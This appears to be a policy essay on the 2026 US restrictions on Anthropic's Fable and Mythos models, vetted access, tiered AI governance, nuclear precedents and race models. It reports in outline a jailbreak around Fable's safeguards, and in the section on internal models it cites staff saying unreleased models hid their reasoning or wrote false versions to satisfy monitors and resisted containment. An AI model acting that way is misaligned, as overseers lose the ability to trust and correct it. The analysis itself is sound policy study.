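On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, though HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, puts that word in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backed the scheme. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and launched it on 9 June with the government's approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

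Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then reportedly showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

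More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions that weekend, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a licence for foreign users, and Fable remained switched off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time".

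Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request to an American company before a launch, and cites a source who explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI complied, starting with 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The company objected that the process kept good tools from the defenders who needed them, and asked for a different process in future.

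On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Claude models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in return: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on rules for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

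These 18 days are good evidence that when companies make up the enforcer tier, the state where they operate may in practice control it. Anthropic had spent two months choosing who could use Mythos. Lutnick replaced its choices by letter, then replaced them again in a second letter two weeks later.

### The government's grounds and the means of appeal

Lutnick made the decision, which the Commerce Department did not publish. It came in an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. This letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

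The letter cites two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the published facts gave some basis for concern about that risk, but found no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

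Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but not the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can acquire some of the technology by training its own model on enough of the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

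Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government's legal case. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Fable's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

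David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known and that GPT-5.5 could also find. The government published no technical evidence that would let outsiders determine who was right. Waiting for a public hearing could have given attackers a weapon if Sacks is right, but if Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over an ability that competitors were still selling.

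Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, which made the order harder to trust. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. A week after the order, Trump added to the confusion by saying that he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

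In practice, Anthropic appealed by negotiating with the department that had issued the order. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

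The two sides disagreed more about how to use the power than about whether the government should have it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. A more detailed proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress create one body to evaluate models and a separate, narrow emergency power to act on its findings. An order would need written reasons, a strict time limit and review by a court. The government could still shut a model down quickly, but it would have to justify the shutdown afterwards.

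### The case for reserving models and the main criticisms

The simplest argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that it could turn flaws into working attacks about as readily as it could find them. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, criminals and defenders would have started using it on the same day, and criminals need only one unpatched flaw. Willison, an independent software developer who lost out because of the decision, thought the extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". Restricting access to organisations that a developer has checked also makes misuse easier to trace.

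Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Willison concedes that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to generate excitement about it. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, had little sympathy when the export order arrived. He said that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it. The choice of partners also affects their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got Mythos Preview at the start, while many smaller rivals had to wait. Amazon was a launch partner, an investor in Anthropic and the reported source of the complaint that led to Fable being taken offline.

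The danger can be real even if the company profits from talking about it. The Firefox results and the serious flaws that partners found are hard to dismiss as advertising, and a company interested only in sales would probably have put the model on general sale sooner. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and scans some open-source projects for free. But whatever the motive, the chosen firms still have an advantage, which a developer could reduce by admitting every applicant who met a published standard.

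Accountability is harder to fix. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, along with the risks. Its Daybreak guidance describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. When a private firm decides which hospitals and power companies get the best defences, its choice has public consequences, even though firms may normally choose their customers.

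Letting a government make the choice did not solve this problem in June. CEPA, a policy institute, objects that the government reviewed and cleared Fable before the launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. It asks who decides when a threat is serious enough, how good the evidence must be, and what process they must follow. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety, because it took strong tools away from defenders. That claim goes too far if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, but the government gave the public no way to find out.

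### Models that stay inside the company

Vetted access lets some outsiders use a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have models that almost nobody outside the companies can use. Some of their staff think it should stay that way. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

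The staff disagree about what to do. Some want to deploy future frontier models only internally. Others believe the companies should stop training new ones, because researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced systems. More optimistic employees think the problem can be fixed. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

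Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview under Glasswing because the wrong people might use it, and checking customers is a sensible response to that risk. The staff Mills describes instead fear that the model itself will deceive the people in charge of it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Checking customers does not address this risk, and the developer's own employees are most exposed to it.

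Mills reports one proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies and sell outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. This is close to the division between agents and services in a two-tier regime, with each company acting as its own enforcer. It would reduce the number of people who could misuse a powerful agent, but the agent could still affect people outside the company. Unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

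## What excluded parties give up and what they are offered

A state in the lower tier promises not to build powerful agents, even for its own hospitals, banks and armed forces, and lets inspectors into its data centres to confirm this. If the trusted enforcers later treat it badly, it will have no such agents of its own to rely on. In return it can expect AI services, protection from rogue agents and perhaps money. Whether that is enough depends on what the state could get by refusing.

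### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted oversight of its use. This policy, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. Article IV of the NPT later made the offer a treaty obligation, committing members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

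The superpowers had not planned to include that promise. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty that would only stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged that several of them could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers took the objections seriously and began revising the draft in late 1967 to add the promise.

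Scholars disagree about how much sharing civilian nuclear technology achieved. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Swango, who argues that the United States never committed to rewarding states that renounced the bomb, and that it helped some countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But most suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments after India's nuclear test in 1974, and the prospect of help persuaded some states to join the NPT. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though alliances with nuclear powers explain part of that.

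The help also came with conditions that suppliers could enforce by stopping it. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes American nuclear expertise as leased to Pakistan and never really shared, and predicts the same for American AI. The sanctions Pakistan suffered show how a supplier can use a recipient's dependence, but they don't show that anyone broke Article IV, because Pakistan built nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

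### When a state would accept

A state gains from joining if

S + P + T − I > qA − B − F

On the left, S is the value of the services, P is the value of protection, T is any payment, and I is the burden of inspection, including the secrets that inspectors might learn. On the right, A is what powerful agents would be worth to the state, q is its chance of building them, B is the resources it would spend trying, and F is the harm it expects from sanctions if it tries.

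S and P should include only what the holders can withhold. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the one behind the services, S is small however good the services are. Similarly, an enforcer that destroys a rogue agent protects everyone the agent would have attacked, including states that refused to join, so P covers only extras such as help defending a member's own networks.

Suppose, with made-up figures in billions of dollars over ten years, that a mid-sized country values the services at 50, the protection at 15 and the payments at 5, and that inspections cost it 10. Joining is then worth 60. If it refuses, it has a 60% chance of building agents worth 200, for an expected value of 120. The attempt would cost 50 and sanctions another 30, which leaves 40, so the country joins. The table gives variations on these figures.

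| Change | Value of joining | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | Join |
| Building costs fall from 50 to 20 | 60 | 70 | Refuse |
| Successful agents are worth 300 | 60 | 100 | Refuse |
| Agents are worth 300 and services 75 | 85 | 100 | Refuse |
| Free models replace 35 of the 50 in services | 25 | 40 | Refuse |

The bargain can fail if agents become cheaper to build, which lowers B, or more valuable, which raises A. Better AI would probably improve the services too, but in the fourth row services and agents both gain 50% in value and the country still leaves, because the agents were worth more to begin with. Each extra $10 billion that successful agents are worth adds $6 billion to the value of refusing, which the holders have to match. If computing were the entire cost of building agents, and that cost fell to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher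 and colleagues cite, the change in the second row would take less than a year.

The holders could get the country to join again with harsher sanctions. In the second row, raising F from 30 to 60 would bring the value of refusing back to 40. The country would then join out of fear, since the offer would be no better than before.

Most countries have almost no chance of building agents themselves and would accept almost any offer, so the trusted enforcers have little reason to make them a good one. The terms have to satisfy the few states that could plausibly build agents. A government therefore has a reason to start a programme before negotiations begin, since a credible programme gets it better terms for stopping.

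A and q are also guesses. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that the advanced economies outside the United States and China don't grasp how far and how fast AI is moving. A government that made this mistake would set A too low, agree to join for little in return, and want to reopen the deal once it saw what agents could do.

### Why payments can unravel

Stafford and Trager model the exchange as a game between a leading state and a lagging one. In each round, both decide whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes a failure, such as an accident, that harms both sides. The first state to collect enough discoveries reaches transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later round. Neither knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.

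Under a sharing pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently.

The leader and the laggard both accept a pact only at certain gaps. In one worked case, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. At a gap of two, both accept the pact. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. The outcome also depends on how much ordinary discoveries along the way are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, and if they are worth a great deal, the two sides won't agree to a pact at any gap.

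Paying a laggard cash to stay out of the race can fail in cases where sharing works. The leader gets further ahead with each discovery, until the laggard has no hope of catching up and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can. Sharing avoids this problem because the laggard can still threaten to resume racing. In other cases in the model, only payments work.

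AI services look more like cash than like shared technology. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, but they don't model this. A country that rents an AI system learns little about how to build one, so the gap would keep growing and the country's threat to resume development would weaken. The services might help the country's own AI researchers catch up, but the holders would then have a good reason to block that use.

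The game also ends when somebody reaches transformative AI, but an enforcer tier has to keep its bargain after that. Stafford and Trager think the dynamics are much the same afterward, because the NPT came after the bomb. Many states that renounced the bomb, however, kept enough industry and expertise to build one later if the treaty failed. A country that stops AI research for ten years may not have that option.

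### Chips in return for supervision

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if it met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Exporters would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. Auditors would then check who held the chips, and manufacturers might add features that verify a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together. Members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement only after all these steps.

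The chips concerned make up less than 1% of high-end chips, and the agreement needs active support from only a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Denying access to new chips would be effective because stockpiled chips become outdated within a few years or even months.

Supplying chips to countries that are denied agents is risky, because a data centre that runs services for a country's hospitals could also run an agent. Every shipment therefore raises q and lowers B. Civilian nuclear help carried the same risk, which is why it came with inspections. Belfield partly avoids the problem by letting any compliant member train advanced AI under supervision, so the agreement works more like a licence than a permanent exclusion. He still expects critics to call it an unfair hierarchy, and thinks big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab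 Emirates could resent it.

### The American chip tiers

The United States came close to running such a system alone. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups of chip buyers. As Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains, 18 close allies kept almost unrestricted access, and adversaries such as China stayed blocked. Most countries fell in between, each capped at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

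A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Its companies could exceed that limit if they accepted security requirements and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. American cloud companies could build in these countries, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

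An earlier deal suggests what excluded parties might have to give up. G42, an Emirati technology company, got access to Nvidia's chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The inspection and payment terms in the inequality don't cover such concessions, but a government would certainly count them.

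Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports complaints from India and Israel, which were left out of the top group. It also identifies a flaw in the rule, which let countries negotiate for more chips but mentioned no way for them to move up to that group. A clearer route would have given Washington more to bargain with and made the scheme look less like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries. The caps would have mattered little to most countries, because few were planning data centres large enough to reach them.

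The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The episode shows that objections from allies and chip companies can end a tiered system before it starts, but not whether the caps would have worked.

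The restrictions soon returned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that formally removed most of the old one and added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil without the chip licence that a Brazilian company would need.

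The new rule also covers some rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Most excluded parties would receive their services through remote access, so holders who offer it would still have to decide which customers and uses to allow.

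### Access in return for duties on extreme risks

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) worries that countries will reject any binding rules on AI if the leaders seem to be blocking others from catching up. He would limit the rules to loss of control over advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and apply them only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train and were far more capable than earlier ones. Governments would keep full control over everything else, from content rules to industrial policy.

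In exchange, the advanced countries would help others adapt open models to their own languages and public services, pool computing power by region, and fund open models as public goods. Stauffacher's example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose weights, data and training methods are all public. He notes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers delivered less than Article IV promised, and he asks for access that is "real, funded, and early".

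The proposal would impose the same duties on American, Chinese and European systems, so on paper it creates no privileged holders. In practice, only a few countries could train a system above the threshold. A two-tier regime could still use the same exchange and offer open models to excluded countries. An open model has a major advantage as compensation because nobody can take it back, but a country can also use it to build agents. If the holders share only models too weak to make dangerous agents, those models will become less valuable as the best systems improve.

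### When holders change their minds

An excluded state gives up its programme now in return for services later, and the holders may then have less reason to keep their promise. The state's engineers leave for other jobs, its chips age, and its threat to restart the programme weakens. In the example above, a 40% chance of never receiving the services would cut their expected value from 50 to 30 and eliminate the advantage of joining.

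The holders may be acting in good faith. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons why American developers and officials might favour some customers over others: rivals can train their own models on the models' answers, buyers can misuse the models, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. A computing shortage would be especially hard on foreign customers, because a government would probably serve its own citizens first.

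Services are the easiest form of compensation to withdraw, whereas chips keep working once delivered. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models within hours. War can also interrupt services. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf the same month disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

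How long the holders keep sharing may depend on whether AI's value is mainly military or mainly economic, a distinction drawn in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* A great power can benefit from a military advantage without sharing it, but it benefits from an economic advantage only when the technology spreads through its economy, and ideally through those of its allies. Enforcer agents are closer to the military case, but the services offered to excluded states could be an ordinary, profitable export, which would give the holders some reason to keep selling them.

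### The frontier premium

The damage from a cut-off depends on what else a country could use. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in October 2026, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They derive four scenarios from the size of this gap and the speed of progress: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

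In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Allies may lobby for tiered access, at least for their government agencies, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect sharp limits on everyone else.

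A two-tier bargain is easiest to sign when the weaker side would suffer most if the other side broke it. A large premium raises S, because nothing else can replace the services, so more states would join. It also makes those states more dependent on the services, so a cut-off would harm them more. With a small premium, the holders have little to offer or threaten with, and states can refuse or leave without losing much.

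Fast progress makes losing access more dangerous, because a country cut off for a year misses more and has further to go to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI employees describe powerful unreleased models, so the advantage of having the best models may already be larger than comparisons of public models indicate.

### Making the promise harder to break

The mildest remedy is a supply guarantee. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) that countries find one or two specialised strengths that AI companies need, and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It also recommends that governments be able to block foreign takeovers of firms with those strengths. But a contract with a company would not have helped in June, when the company's own government ordered the cut-off. A useful guarantee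 would have to bind that government too, and preferably require the computers that run the services to be in the customer's country. The model's holders would then have to worry about theft there.

Shared ownership offers more security than a customer's access, because an owner is harder to cut off. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced AI together in a public-private partnership. Allies would get a say in the project, although much of the hardware could still be on American soil.

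Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models without the United States. In an interview published by Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He describes a highly independent company that governments would pay for as they pay for warplanes, without expecting a profit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually but can keep some real choice by working together. Such a project would not make exclusion more acceptable, because its members would be trying to escape it. An enforcer tier would have to admit them or stop them.

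Leicht expects Washington to resist with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips. He wants the coalition to threaten to withhold things that American chip supply depends on, such as ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also favour this kind of leverage. They consider it useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. It resembles the laggard's threat in the sharing model, but has the advantage of not requiring those who use it to be near the frontier in AI itself.

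If the Dutch carried out this kind of threat, they would lose export income and perhaps American military protection. The threat may also stop working if the holders learn to make the machines themselves. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests a friendlier approach, in which allies help the United States stay ahead of China and receive continued access as a reward, but it says that securing the reward is the hard part. The best time for allies to ask for binding terms is while the holders still need their help.

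The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could demand guarantees, or even a place in the upper tier, because controls on chips would fail without their cooperation. Most other countries lack this leverage because chip makers could get the same supplies elsewhere. For those countries, a model they can download and keep may be worth more than a promise of better services.

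## Whether a closed tier slows the race to build agents

Supporters of an enforcer tier often argue that fewer developers would mean slower and safer development. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may face a similar trade-off. If most competitors dropped out, the rest could spend longer on safety. Most mathematical models of such races support this argument, but in some, hostility between the remaining developers can matter as much as their number. Closing the tier could also start a rush to get in and drive some excluded parties into secret projects.

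### A race in which cutting corners helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

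A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, also runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining number, μ, measures how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a big advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 6.

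Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.3 and a 60% chance of disaster. To beat that score, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to lower its safety that far. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

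Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In this table, *x* is a team's own capability, Δ is the leader's lead over the second team, and *K* is *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Safety is at most 1.

| Capabilities a team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
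| None, not even its own | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Only its own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n*+1)*K*) if μ < *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n*+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n*+1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)μⁿ) |

For two teams that know only their own capability, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, *K* is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56%. With five teams, *K* is 3 and the chance is 1 − 5/(6 × 3), or 72%. The next table gives the results for all three cases, with enmity still at 0.5.

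| Capabilities a team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

### When an extra team adds danger

If the teams know everyone's capability, an extra team always makes a disaster more likely, because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. The leader's average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, adding a team to a race of *n* raises the danger only when μ is below *e*(*n* + 1). Above that level, every team chooses complete safety.

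An extra team can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut corners because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams are more careful. If μ is large, a risky winner is possible only when every team is weak, which becomes less likely with each team that joins. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. If μ is small, even the best team takes risks, and Armstrong and colleagues write that more teams will then certainly make matters worse. By their formula, however, a third team slightly lowers the danger if enmity is below one-seventh.

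In this model, the race is safest when no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own. Knowing everyone's capability is less safe than knowing only one's own when μ is 6, but safer when μ is 1.

Under these formulas, the effect of a closed tier also depends heavily on who is left in it. With μ = 1 and everyone's capability known, the chance of disaster is 67% both for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1. A regime that reduced five moderately hostile developers to two bitter rivals would therefore barely reduce the risk.

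### What later models add

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the lower-scoring state win sometimes. A number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how often. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 73% of the time when *m* is 5 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the paper's main example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer while *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners on safety if they learn that they are level.

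They also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states are then less careful, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case is closer to an enforcer tier, in which several holders would run powerful agents at the same time.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how long competing laboratories take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance, and four or five take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. If three laboratories all followed a common rule on how much computing to use for research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario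 as assumptions, so the comparisons are more informative than the figures themselves. They suggest that removing one of three competitors helps much less than slowing all three.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead by hurrying. Immediate publication is the opposite of a closed tier. In practice the laboratories would keep some work private, and the published findings would also help foreign rivals and anyone trying to build a rogue agent.

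Economists disagree about whether fewer competitors are safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. She suggested that policy could limit the number of competitors and then support those left, so that they could afford both safety and new capabilities.

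A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn, had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and extra players make the competition less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity can last. If this model is right, reducing the field from five to two would not help, and the regime would need to know which player to remove.

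### A rush to get in

A regime that announces when it will close gives every developer near the cutoff a reason to speed up. If it will admit three developers, the third and fourth have the most to gain from cutting corners, even if the leader is well ahead. Losing also becomes worse, because the losers will be shut out and may have to live under the winners' rules. This amounts to greater enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. With five teams, μ = 1 and everyone's capability known, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The rush to get in could therefore do more harm than having fewer developers later prevents.

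The NPT largely avoided this problem because its cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Bombs also took years to build, so a country that started after hearing about the negotiations would have been too late to qualify.

Negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave states more warning. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, presenting them as its final series before signing. China kept testing until July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. Both countries already had the bomb, so they were rushing to finish testing rather than to acquire nuclear weapons. But their tests show that states may do more of something just before they agree to stop.

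The risk is greater with AI because developers can catch up faster. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's restricted model in about three months, while governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty. A past cut-off date would remove the reason to hurry, but only if inspectors could establish what each developer had on that date. Otherwise, a developer with unreleased models could claim to have qualified all along, or rush to build a new one and backdate it.

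### Rivalry inside the tier

Closing the tier does not stop its members from competing. Even a tier of two states might contain half a dozen competing companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players but acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may also be racing.

Two rivals may still slow down if they think the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is low, they can't sustain a slower pace. If it is high, they can, and racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either pace can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A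 tier of two would therefore not guarantee caution, especially if its members thought the risk was small.

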